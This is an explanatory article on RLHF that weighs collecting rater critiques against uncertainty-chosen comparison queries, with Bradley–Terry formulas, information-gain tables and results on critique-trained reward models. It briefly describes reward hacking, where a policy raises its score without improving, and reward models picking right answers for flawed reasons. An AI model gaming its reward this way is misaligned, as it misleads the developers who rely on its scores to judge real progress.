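# Dividing human feedback between critiques and exploratory queries over the course of RLHF

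## What critiques and exploratory queries are, and why their order is disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula to measure it. For example, they may be able to tell whether an answer is helpful or whether a robot moves considerately around a kitchen. Developers of language models use RLHF in the later stages of training, and it played a large part in turning programs that only continue text into assistants that answer questions.

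Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. A team therefore works within a feedback budget, which is the total rater time or money it has for judgments during training. It can spend this budget on critiques, in which a rater says what is good or bad about a single output, or on exploratory queries, which ask raters to judge the outputs where the system's model of human preferences is weakest. There are reasonable arguments for starting with either, and for not choosing between them.

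### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It turns prompts (or, for a robot, the states of its surroundings) into outputs, which people judge. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments by giving each output a score. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher, and the loop repeats with new outputs from the changed policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reduces the many variants of RLHF to this alternation between learning a reward and training the policy on it.

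RLHF uses a reward model because people can't rate every output that the policy produces in training. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) notes that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions, had only about 30,000 instances of human feedback in its training data. The reward model extends such judgments to all the policy's outputs, including some quite unlike any that a rater saw. If it scores those wrongly, the policy can raise its score without improving, which is known as reward hacking.

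Most teams gather the judgments as comparisons, also called preferences: a rater sees two outputs and says which is better. To turn such answers into scores, the standard recipe assumes that a rater prefers output A to output B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

where R is the score. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts an even split among raters. A lead of one point predicts that 73% will choose the higher output, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the answers that raters actually gave are most probable. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so a comparison never says whether either output was any good. Lambert makes the same point from practice: both answers in a pair can be wrong, and the pair is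 still usable if one is less wrong.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) formalizes the repeated version of the loop. In each round, the current policy answers a prompt twice, a person or another AI model labels the better answer, and the next policy is trained on all the pairs collected so far. Judgments on outputs of the current policy are called on-policy. Lambert treats them as the most useful kind, though he applies the term loosely to include outputs from the same family of models. He also reports that in commercial work, vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, a typical contract runs for six weeks, and data collection for Meta's Llama 2 had 14 stages. A team that buys its data this way can change the feedback it requests between batches, but not between individual queries.

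Early in training, the policy makes gross mistakes that almost anyone can spot. After several rounds, both outputs in a pair may be decent, and the rater has to weigh a clearer explanation against a more complete one. Separability, meaning how reliably a rater can tell the better of two outputs from the worse, should therefore tend to fall as training succeeds. Meanwhile, the reward model is trained on more and more judgments. The order is disputed because these two trends seem to support different choices.

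### One output and three forms of feedback

Suppose the prompt asks for a short notice telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday from nine to noon, and the policy writes: "We are delighted to announce maintenance work in the building this week. Please plan accordingly." A rater could respond in any of these forms:

| Form | What the rater supplies |
|---|---|
| Critique | "The notice leaves out the water, the day and the hours. 'Delighted' is the wrong word for bad news." |
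| Refinement | "The water will be off on Tuesday from nine to noon. Please fill a jug beforehand and leave the taps closed." |
| Comparison | Next to a second output, "No water Tuesday morning, sorry!", the rater marks the second as better. |

A refinement is an improved version of an output, written by the person or model giving feedback. Roboticists call it a correction. It is the hardest kind of feedback to give, because the rater has to be able to do the task.

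The comparison is quick, but it records only that the second notice is better, not why. A reward model could learn from it that tenants should hear about the water, that short notices are good, or that apologies are. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as a known weakness, because each comparison carries little information and reward models that learn from comparisons are prone to credit the wrong feature. The critique identifies the fault explicitly, but it gives the rater no second output to compare against. A rater who judges outputs one at a time has to keep the same standard all day, which Kaufmann and colleagues think puts a great burden on people.

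*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises the difference by treating feedback as a choice. The rater picks one answer from a set of possible answers, and a fixed rule, the grounding function, maps that answer to the behaviour it concerns. A comparison offers two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. A correction offers as many answers as there are alternative ways to behave. A descriptive judgment attaches a value to a particular action in a particular state, which is similar to underlining one bad phrase. The richer forms can carry more information, but a tired rater may provide far less than they allow.

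Researchers define "critique" differently. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for an explicit verdict on a single output, often just "good" or "bad", and put natural-language remarks in a separate class. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) groups critiques with numerical ratings and reserves "descriptive feedback" for comments on particular features of behaviour. In the broad sense, a critique is any feedback on what is good or bad in one output, given in words or by marking its parts. This covers both a bare thumbs-down and a paragraph of explanation, which differ greatly in the effort they take and the information they provide, so a team may learn little about one from an experiment on the other.

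Metz and colleagues built their taxonomy from a survey of 141 papers. It sorts feedback along nine dimensions, including the rater's intent, whether the judgment is absolute or relative to another output, and whether the rater volunteers it or responds to a request. They also list seven qualities of good feedback, some of which conflict. They expect comparisons to be the most consistent form, since the rater has few possible answers and a reference to compare against. Richer forms let people express more, but they take more effort and are less consistent. Much of this is reasoning from the literature, and they call for rigorous experiments with human subjects to check it.

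### The form of the answer and the choice of the item

"Critique" refers to the form of a rater's answer, while "exploratory" refers to how the item was chosen. A team decides these separately, and Metz and colleagues also separate them in their formalism. One part describes what the rater supplies, and another, the target distribution, describes which pieces of behaviour the rater is shown, whether they are sampled at random or chosen by some strategy.

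The strategy usually looks for epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove, rather than the noise that comes from raters' disagreements and slips. One common way to find it is to train several reward models on the same judgments and look for outputs on which their scores diverge. Other methods rank candidates by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward that an answer would bring. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) focuses more narrowly on uncertainty about the score differences that matter most for improving the policy, since a doubtful score on an output that no sensible policy would produce is not worth a rater's time.

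Crossing the two choices gives four kinds of purchase, here with the tenants' notice:

| | Item chosen at random | Item chosen for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Critique** | The rater receives an arbitrary notice from today's outputs and writes what is wrong with it. | The rater receives the notice on which the reward models' scores diverge most and writes what is wrong with it. |
| **Comparison** | The rater receives two arbitrary notices for the same prompt and picks the better. | The rater receives two notices that different reward models rank in opposite orders and picks the better. |

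Researchers have worked in all four cells. Sampling two answers from the current policy and labelling them, as in the rounds described earlier, is a comparison on random items. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* proposes requesting a comparison only when uncertainty about the pair is large. The critique row has precedents in robotics. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method by Cui and Niekum in which the robot selects stretches of its own behaviour and a person marks the good and bad segments. The paper also includes a baseline that picks the starting points at random.

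The usual argument about ordering covers only two of the table's four cells, critiques of random outputs and comparisons of uncertain ones. This contrast is natural because comparisons are the standard form of feedback in RLHF, and much of the work on choosing queries assumes them. However, the two cells differ in both the type of feedback and the way outputs are chosen. If a run that begins with critiques of random outputs beats one that begins with comparisons of uncertain outputs, the critiques may have helped, or the method for finding uncertain outputs may have worked badly. Adding a run that begins with critiques of uncertain outputs would help separate these explanations. Filling all four cells would be better still, but would require another run.

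### Three rival schedules

Giving critiques first fits most people's experience of teaching. Early outputs have plain faults, like the notice that doesn't mention the water, and a critique names a fault that a reward model would otherwise have to infer from many preference pairs. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) estimates that one high-quality critique is worth roughly 40 ordinary preference pairs, although that figure is for critiques written by a model and does not compare early training with late. Comparisons can also work poorly when the policy is weak. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that behaviour early in training can be so bad, or so irrelevant to the task, that it is unnatural to ask anyone to choose between two samples of it.

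There is a partial precedent for collecting the richer feedback first. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common two-phase arrangement in which demonstrations of the task initialise the reward model and comparisons then refine it. Metz and colleagues expect feedback that people generate themselves to offer strong guidance "especially at lower skill levels". Both observations partly support the critiques-first view, but they concern demonstrations and corrections, where the person shows what to do, more than remarks on what went wrong.

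The case for exploration first is based on the reward model instead of the outputs. This model has been trained on the fewest judgments at the start, so the answer to a well-chosen query should improve it most then, and whatever it gets right or wrong affects every later policy update. The reasoning comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning that studies which examples are worth labelling. Kaufmann and colleagues summarise its main idea as reducing epistemic uncertainty quickly. They do not recommend putting exploratory comparisons before critiques, and the idea does not clearly support that order, because a reward model with hardly any data is uncertain about nearly everything. Picking its most uncertain item may then be little better than picking at random. It could be worse if the policy will soon stop producing outputs like that item, a kind of wasted query that Kaufmann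 and colleagues warn about.

Research on multi-objective optimisation, the search for solutions that trade several goals against each other, offers some support for saving expensive feedback until late in training. *QUIVER* (2026) presents a method for choosing among kinds of preference query in that field. It suggests that in RLHF the costlier, more informative queries may be justified when fine-tuning is nearly complete and the model has to distinguish between responses that are all good. On that view, a detailed critique is wasted on an obvious blunder because a cheaper comparison would expose it just as well. The suggestion is an extrapolation from optimisation problems to RLHF, but it shows that considering cost doesn't necessarily favour collecting rich feedback first.

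Other researchers would rather not order the types at all. They argue that critiques and comparisons teach different things and that a team needs both throughout. A critique can raise a fault that nobody thought to ask about. A comparison provides a ranking for a pair the reward model is uncertain about, and a rater may be able to give that ranking without being able to explain it. Kaufmann and colleagues report work that mixes informative but demanding queries with easier ones to reduce the burden on the person answering, and a system that lets people choose among demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. Metz and colleagues argue for blending types dynamically, partly because each has its own biases and a combination can help correct them. They also concede that different sources may contradict each other, in which case the team needs more samples to make up for the added variance. Blending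 is harder on a fixed budget, because saving money for critiques in the last month leaves less for critiques in the first, when they may have been worth several times as much.

Much of the disagreement is about measurable quantities. Starting with critiques makes sense if the value of a critique falls steeply as faults become subtle. Starting with exploratory queries makes sense if the reward model's early estimates of its own uncertainty are good enough to guide the choice of queries. If neither condition holds, a constant mixture loses little and saves the team from devising a switching rule, which decides when, or for which items, one type of feedback replaces the other.

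Kaufmann and colleagues write that the best type of feedback depends on the task, the user and the agent, and that it "may also change over time as the agent learns more about the task". They do not say in which direction, and their survey focuses on control problems such as robotics, with less attention to language models. Metz and colleagues point to the same gap, noting that researchers have widely studied how to pick queries within a single type of feedback but have done little work on how to query across several types.

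## Measuring what a query would teach at a given stage

How much a comparison or critique teaches the reward model depends on when in training a team asks for it. A team can calculate this for comparisons, because the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer limits how much that answer can reveal. Critiques have no equally settled formula, so the argument for them is less exact.

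### What a comparison reveals as outputs separate

The Bradley–Terry formula follows from giving every output a positive weight, the exponential of its reward, and assuming that a rater picks each output of a pair with a probability proportional to its weight. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, write it in this form:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(R(A))}{\exp(R(A)) + \exp(R(B))} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = R(A) - R(B)$$

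Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(R(A)) gives the second, which is the logistic function of the reward gap d. The odds that A wins are e to the power d, so each extra point in the gap multiplies them by about 2.7.

Call the probability p. The product p(1−p) is the slope of the logistic curve at that gap, so it measures how much the raters' answers would shift if the gap were slightly different. The entropy of the answer, −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), measures how unpredictable the answer is to someone who already knows the gap. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Both quantities fall quickly as the outputs separate:

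| Gap d | Probability p that A wins | p(1−p) | Entropy of the answer | Answers needed to estimate d with a standard error of half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 16 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.53 bits | 38 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.13 bits | 226 |

The last column follows from the slope, because the standard error after n answers is roughly 1/√(n·p(1−p)). A team needs 14 times as many answers to estimate a gap of four points as precisely as a gap of zero.

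*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) extends this reasoning from one gap to a whole reward model. It multiplies p(1−p) by a term that grows with the difference between the two outputs' features, the numbers the network uses to represent each output. The product is the pair's contribution to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a model's parameters. By this measure, a good comparison pairs outputs that differ in many respects but appeal to raters about equally. Two almost identical notices score badly even though p is near 0.5, because their features hardly differ. A pair with a huge quality gap also scores badly. Shen and colleagues compare it to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's strength.

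The numbers in the table are valid only if a point of reward always means the same thing to a rater. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a version of the model with an adjustable noise level, which matters relative to the spread of the rewards. If raters never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only the order of the outputs. Before using a two-point gap as a threshold, a team therefore needs to check how often raters choose the output that its reward model scores two points higher.

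When raters compare the notice that omits the day with a complete one, nearly all of them will choose the complete notice. If the reward model already predicts this with 98% confidence, it can learn at most 0.14 bits from the verdict on average. A critique of the same bad notice identifies what is wrong with it. If 16 faults were equally likely, naming the right one would supply four bits, and the remark "it leaves out the day" also applies to every other notice with that fault. The reward model may gain less than four bits because the rater may write something vague, and it can't use the remark at all if it can learn only from comparisons.

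*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) makes this intuition more precise with the transfer eluder dimension, which is small when a single piece of feedback removes much of the uncertainty about the reward. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies this measure to critiques and proves that learning from them is no harder than learning from numerical rewards, provided that the critiques contain the information in the reward. The advantage can be large when a reward only marks the one correct answer. For example, if someone guessing a four-digit code learns only that a guess is wrong, they rule out one of 10,000 possibilities. With feedback that identifies the wrong digits, they can find the code within ten tries by guessing 0000, then 1111, and so on. However, the proof compares critiques only with numerical rewards, and it assumes that the critiques are informative,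 which a team with real raters would need to check.

### Why some guarantees grow exponentially with the reward range

Several proven bounds on how many comparisons an RLHF algorithm needs to reach a near-optimal policy grow exponentially with the reward range, the largest possible difference in reward between two outputs. The flat ends of the logistic curve also explain this growth.

Chen and colleagues trace the cause to one step in the proofs. Comparisons allow an algorithm to estimate the probability that one output beats another, but the theorem concerns rewards. The proof has to convert an error in probability into an error in reward, and it does this by dividing by the slope:

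$$\text{error in reward} \approx \frac{\text{error in } p}{p(1-p)}$$

Where the curve is almost flat, a tiny error in probability can correspond to a large error in reward. Raters pick the worse output about 18 times in a thousand when the reward gap is four points, and two or three times in a thousand when it is six. Telling these gaps apart takes a great many comparisons, even though they differ by two points.

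The inverse of the slope at a gap of d is exactly 2 + e^d + e^(−d). It equals 4 at a gap of zero, 57 at a gap of four and about 22,000 at a gap of ten. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* uses its value at the largest possible gap as a constant, κ, that measures how hard it is to recover rewards from preferences. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the bound on regret, the total reward lost while learning, grows with the square root of κ. When the largest possible gap is ten, that square root is about 148, which is much smaller than κ but still grows exponentially with the gap.

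Chen and colleagues argue that the exponential factor reflects a real weakness of some common methods. Several algorithms compare an output from the current policy with one from the starting model, meaning the model before RLHF. Once the policy has improved, it wins nearly all of these comparisons, even if it is still far from the best policy, and the results can no longer be used to improve it further. In a test with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the policy's win rate against the starting model rose from 86.95% to 91.24% between the second and third rounds when both outputs came from the current policy, and from 86.83% to 89.44% when one came from the starting model. The difference fits the explanation, but it is small, and a reward model supplied the labels.

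Their own algorithm periodically replaces the source of the second output with an improved policy, which keeps the gaps small. Its bound grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. Ignoring all other factors in the bounds, the seventh power is larger than the exponential until the range exceeds about 21, so the theorem doesn't show that the method needs fewer labels at moderate ranges. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that similarly avoids the exponential by counting lost win probability instead of lost reward.

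The exponentials in this literature have more than one source. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) both prove bounds for the Bradley–Terry model that are exponential in η, a parameter of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The 2026 paper removes a term for the complexity of the reward functions considered but leaves the exponential in η unchanged.

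These results are mainly a reason to be wary of scheduling early comparisons between outputs of very different quality. A team can instead collect critiques or pair outputs that are closer in quality, and the bounds give no reason to prefer either option.

### Expected information gain

Comparing outputs of similar quality can teach little if raters can't tell them apart, as *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows. A household robot, for example, might know only that its user wants it to move at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. If it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, the answer would eliminate half the possibilities if the user could tell the difference, but they can't. The paper also proves that volume removal, a popular method for choosing queries, gives its highest possible rating to a query whose options are identical.

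A better measure must separate uncertainty about the reward from randomness in the rater's answer. Bayesian preference inference does this by keeping a set of candidate reward functions, each with a probability. When a rater answers, the algorithm multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under that candidate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The expected information gain of a query is how much this update would reduce, on average, the entropy of the distribution over candidates.

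For a large model, computing that entropy directly is usually intractable. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use an equivalent formula that needs only the entropy of the rater's answer:

$$\text{expected information gain} = h(\bar{p}) - \overline{h(p)}$$

Here h is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, and the bar means an average over the hypotheses. In words, the gain is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Four cases with two equally likely hypotheses show how it behaves:

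| Chance that A wins, by hypothesis | Averaged prediction | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Average entropy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 bits | 0.73 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

If every hypothesis predicts a 0.5 probability that the rater picks A, the answer gives no information about which hypothesis is true. If two hypotheses predict 0.9 and 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5, but the answer helps tell them apart. Suppose the two start out equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the rater picks A, their probabilities become 90% and 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the answer has provided 0.53 bits of information.

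Bıyık and colleagues interpret the same formula as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty in giving it. The best query therefore has an answer that is hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give. Houlsby and colleagues point out that methods that use only the averaged prediction can keep returning to items with noisy answers, because they can't distinguish noise from ignorance.

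Early in training, even a pair that every rater finds obvious can be informative. One hypothesis about the reward may favor notices that give the day, while another favors a cheerful tone. If the two predict opposite winners for the pair, the comparison gives half a bit of information or more. It gives almost none only after the reward model has learned that the day matters. Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing queries by information gain produced especially easy questions at the start of learning. Anyone who wants to collect critiques first therefore has to show, rather than assume, that a critique gives more information for its price than a well-chosen early comparison.

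Bıyık and colleagues include cost in the same calculation by subtracting it from each query's gain, and they stop asking when no remaining query is worth its cost. Extending this to critiques would require a rater model that gives the probability of every remark a rater might make under each hypothesis. It would also require a way to convert between bits and minutes of rater time.

### Three meanings of "easy"

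A plan to collect critiques while outputs are "easy" needs a definition of "easy". It might mean that raters agree about an item, that the policy is confident in its output, or that two samples from the policy differ widely in quality. The usual measure of confidence is perplexity, calculated from the probabilities the policy assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) it wrote. A perplexity of 1 means every token had a probability of 100%. A perplexity of 10 means the policy was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

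These properties can point in opposite directions:

| Item | Do raters agree? | Is the policy confident? | Do two samples differ widely in quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy writes nearly the same notice every time and always omits the day. | Yes, they all see the fault. | Yes | No, both samples have the fault. |
| The water will be off on Tuesday. Half the notices say Tuesday and half say Thursday. | Yes | No, at the word that matters | Often |
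| The policy words a correct notice in dozens of equally good ways. | Yes, they call it a tie. | No | No |
| Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer takes 53 words and another 356. | No | Either is possible. | It depends on whom one asks. |

The necklace question comes from a real dataset of human preferences that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use in *Diverging Preferences* to study why raters disagree. The notices are invented, but theoretical work describes a problem similar to the notice that always omits the day. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* warns that two outputs from one policy become more alike as the policy grows more deterministic, so its method draws one of them from an older policy.

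How a team defines an easy item can determine when it stops collecting critiques. Suppose it plans to collect them until items stop being easy. If training makes the policy steadily more deterministic, its perplexity falls, so a team that measures ease by perplexity finds items increasingly easy and never switches to exploratory queries. The gap between two samples also shrinks, so a team that measures ease by that gap finds items harder and would switch early. For the notice without a day, an early switch would mean that a rater has to compare two outputs with the same fault when the rater could name it in a single critique.

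Of these measures, rater agreement is the closest to separability. A team that uses perplexity or a reward-model score instead makes an additional assumption, which it should test on its own data.

### What the practical estimators cost and how they mislead

Asking several people to judge the same item measures rater agreement directly, but it multiplies the cost of labelling each item. Zhang and colleagues analysed two datasets that kept every rater's answer. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and disagreed on 39% of them. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs and disagreed on 24%. Both counts exclude pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Small panels are also noisy, because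 four independent raters will be unanimous one time in eight even if p is exactly 0.5.

Disagreement between raters does not always mean that two outputs are close in quality. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one output while others strongly preferred the other. The Bradley–Terry model gives each output a single reward, so it can represent such a split only as a near tie. A team that also treats these splits as near ties will keep collecting comparisons to settle differences in taste.

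The reward-score margin, the absolute difference between two outputs' scores, is far easier to compute, since the team only has to run both outputs through the reward model. But the margin comes from the same model whose gaps the team is trying to find. For one reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2, the margin averaged 1.57 on pairs where raters agreed and 1.34 on pairs where they strongly disagreed, so it barely distinguished the two groups.

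A wide margin can even favour the wrong output. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair in which the reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's implicit margin favoured the correct one by 5.5 points. The implicit margin compares how much training has raised or lowered the policy's probability of writing each answer. *Less is More* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between implicit margins and margins from a separate reward model. It also shows that a pair with a wide margin under one strong reward model can be ambiguous under another with similar benchmark results.

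The margin also leaves out the reward model's uncertainty about its own scores. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) gives an approximation that corrects for this by moving the predicted probability towards 0.5 as the uncertainty grows. If the estimated gap is two points with a standard deviation of three, the chance that A wins is about 72%, compared with 88% when calculated from the margin alone.

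Ensemble disagreement addresses that omission but requires training and running several reward models. Their predictions can stand in for the hypotheses in the formula for expected information gain, but teams can easily measure disagreement in scores instead of predictions. If two reward models put the gap between two responses at four and eight points, they differ by four points but predict the same winner, and a comparison would yield only 0.008 bits. If they put it at plus one and minus one, they differ by only two points but predict opposite winners, and the comparison would yield 0.16 bits, 20 times as much. Raw scores are an even worse measure than gaps, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores changes the measured disagreement without changing any prediction. Members of an ensemble may also make the same errors. *Less is More* finds that implicit margins from Llama models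 of one and three billion parameters correlate strongly, so agreement between related models is weak evidence that either is right.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, call ensembles a crude approximation to information gain. They note that the original 2017 version of deep RLHF used an ensemble to select queries and that its developers saw performance fall on some tasks. They instead train one reward model and calculate how sharply its error rises as the weights of its last layer move away from their fitted values. The more gently the error rises in a given direction, the wider the range of plausible weights in that direction. This technique, the Laplace approximation, gives a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, and from it a mean and a variance for every score. Restricting it to the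 last layer, which has about 512 parameters, reduces the computation, but the variance then leaves out uncertainty about features that the earlier layers failed to extract.

Cercola and colleagues tested the method on a 70-million-parameter language model, which is tiny by current standards, and used another reward model in place of human raters. With 1,400 comparisons, their best setting predicted 59.7% of held-out preferences correctly, against 56.1% for ordinary RLHF, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run, and the best setting gave no weight to exploring uncertain pairs. The researchers suggest that exploration helps less once the reward model has enough data, which would be a reason not to save exploratory queries for late in training. A single run is weak evidence for that, especially since ordinary RLHF scored lower with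 more data than with less.

Perplexity requires the least extra computation of the estimators, because the policy already computes the probabilities as it writes. However, it doesn't measure whether raters would agree. A policy can assign high probability to a wrong output, as with the notice that always omits the day, and high perplexity may reflect only a choice between "nine to noon" and "9 am to 12 pm". A team that wants to assign feedback types by perplexity could first have several people judge a small random sample from each batch, and check whether they agree more on the items with low perplexity.

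## Using critiques while faults are plain

A reward model that learns only from comparisons can't use a remark such as "it doesn't say which day". Researchers have developed several ways to use such remarks in training. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from AI critics, and much of it from tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems. It is better evidence of what a model can learn from a good critique than of what critiques human raters would write.

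### From a remark to a training signal

One option is to turn critiques into comparisons, which requires no change to the reward model. The policy writes a notice and a rater criticises it. The policy then receives both the notice and the critique and writes a revision, such as "The water will be off on Tuesday from nine to noon." The team records the revision as preferred to the original and fits the Bradley–Terry model as usual. The two notices differ mainly in the faults the rater named, which leaves fewer irrelevant features for the reward model to learn from. However, nobody has compared the two notices, so the label may be wrong, for example if the revision adds the day but gets the hours wrong. The team has to pay for a check or accept the noise.

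Alternatively, the reward model can take the critique as input. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* appends a critique to each output in an ordinary comparison, and the reward model scores each output together with its critique. A person still decides which output should score higher. However, this kind of reward model needs a critique for every output it scores, and during policy training only a language model can write that many.

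A critique can also become a set of rewards for individual tokens. A model uses the critique to identify the faulty words and lower their rewards, and the training algorithm then makes those words less likely instead of penalising the whole notice. "Delighted" would lose points, but "maintenance work" would not. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, cite two earlier methods that train reward models to do this. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, object that it reduces the text to the same kind of numerical signal as ordinary reinforcement learning. Omissions are also hard to penalise this way, since the missing day has no word to mark.

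Song and colleagues instead teach the policy directly. The policy answers a prompt, receives a critique and revises its answer. Training then adjusts the probability of the revision given the original prompt alone. Because the critique is no longer in the prompt, the policy has to learn to write at the first attempt what it could previously write only with help. Something still has to score the revisions, or the policy would imitate bad ones. The strength of each update is

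$$A = R(\text{revision}) - \text{average } R \text{ of the first attempts}$$

where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one of eight first attempts is correct and all eight revisions are. Each revision then gets a weight of 7/8. The more usual method subtracts the average of the revisions themselves, which would leave a weight of zero and teach the policy nothing, even though the critiques had worked perfectly. Once seven of the eight first attempts are correct, the weight falls to 1/8. The effect of critiques therefore fades without any schedule as the policy stops needing them, and a team that pays for each critique could use the same number to find prompts that are no longer worth criticising.

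Song and colleagues also test a method that trains the policy to predict the critique, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. When an attempt fails, the policy then has a paragraph to learn from instead of only a reward of zero.

### Where the figure of 40 comparisons comes from

The estimate that a good critique is worth about 40 comparisons comes from an experiment on reward models. The researchers took 5,000 comparisons labelled by human annotators and had GPT-4 Turbo critique both outputs in each. They used this data to train a reward model from Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command base model. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, it scored higher than a version trained on 200,000 comparisons without critiques, which is 40 times as many. The estimate therefore describes the value of one human comparison with two AI critiques attached,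 not a critique written by a human rater.

The ratio falls quickly with weaker critics:

| Critic | Plain comparisons that match 5,000 with critiques | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | More than 200,000 | Over 40 |
| Command R+ | About 90,000 | 18 |
| Command R or Llama 2 70B Chat | About 62,000 | 12 |

Poor critiques can make a reward model less accurate. When a reward model started from the Llama 2 7B base model, critiques from Llama 2 7B Chat lowered its accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning section from 54.5% to 43.1%, and on the safety section from 60% to 38.8%. The effect also depends on the starting model. The same critic did little damage to a reward model that started from the larger Command base. When the starting model was Command R, which had already trained on a large amount of preference data, plain comparisons gave the best average score. Even GPT-4 Turbo's critiques lowered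 that reward model's reasoning accuracy from 90.3% to 87.1%, though they raised its accuracy on trick questions from 73.9% to 82.5%.

The advantage of critiques over plain comparisons also shrank as the data grew. With Command R+ as the critic, it was largest between 5,000 and 50,000 comparisons and had mostly gone by 200,000. This supports collecting critiques early, when the reward model has been trained on little data.

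However, the experiment doesn't support collecting critiques on the grounds that faults are plain. Annotators marked 86.6% of the original 5,000 pairs as only "slightly better" and 0.8% as "significantly better". The critiques were valuable on pairs already close in quality, where the critiques-first proposal would have switched to exploratory comparisons. The experiment also didn't vary how obvious the faults were.

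The results behind the average score are uneven. On ordinary chat prompts, the reward model with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques picked the better answer only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Scores on those prompts reached 91% when training used about 10,000 pairs, so the ratio of 40 probably doesn't hold for simple chat.

Some of the benefit may also come from the critic's own verdict, which the reward model can pick up from the critique's tone. To test this, the researchers asked Command R+ to score the test answers directly from 0 to 10. It ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 81% for a reward model given Command R+'s critiques. But a result so far below chance suggests that it gave most pairs equal scores, which counted as errors, so the test is inconclusive. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the reward models' scores.

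### Human critiques on HelpSteer3

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human-written critiques with generative reward models, which write a critique of both outputs before naming the better one. Training normally rewards such a model only for naming the right output. Since there are only two options, the model can often earn the reward by guessing, even when its critique is badly argued.

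Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct choices on the validation set of HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that includes human critiques. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised seven-billion-parameter reward model. Correct choices with flawed reasons were rare on maths problems, because it is hard to reach the right number by accident.

Their remedy gives the reward model one point for a correct choice, plus a bonus if its critique makes the same main points as the human one. GPT-5 mini extracts the main points from both critiques and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the reward model found most of the human's points and added few of its own. The bonus applies when the score is above 0.5. A wrong choice gets no points, regardless of the critique.

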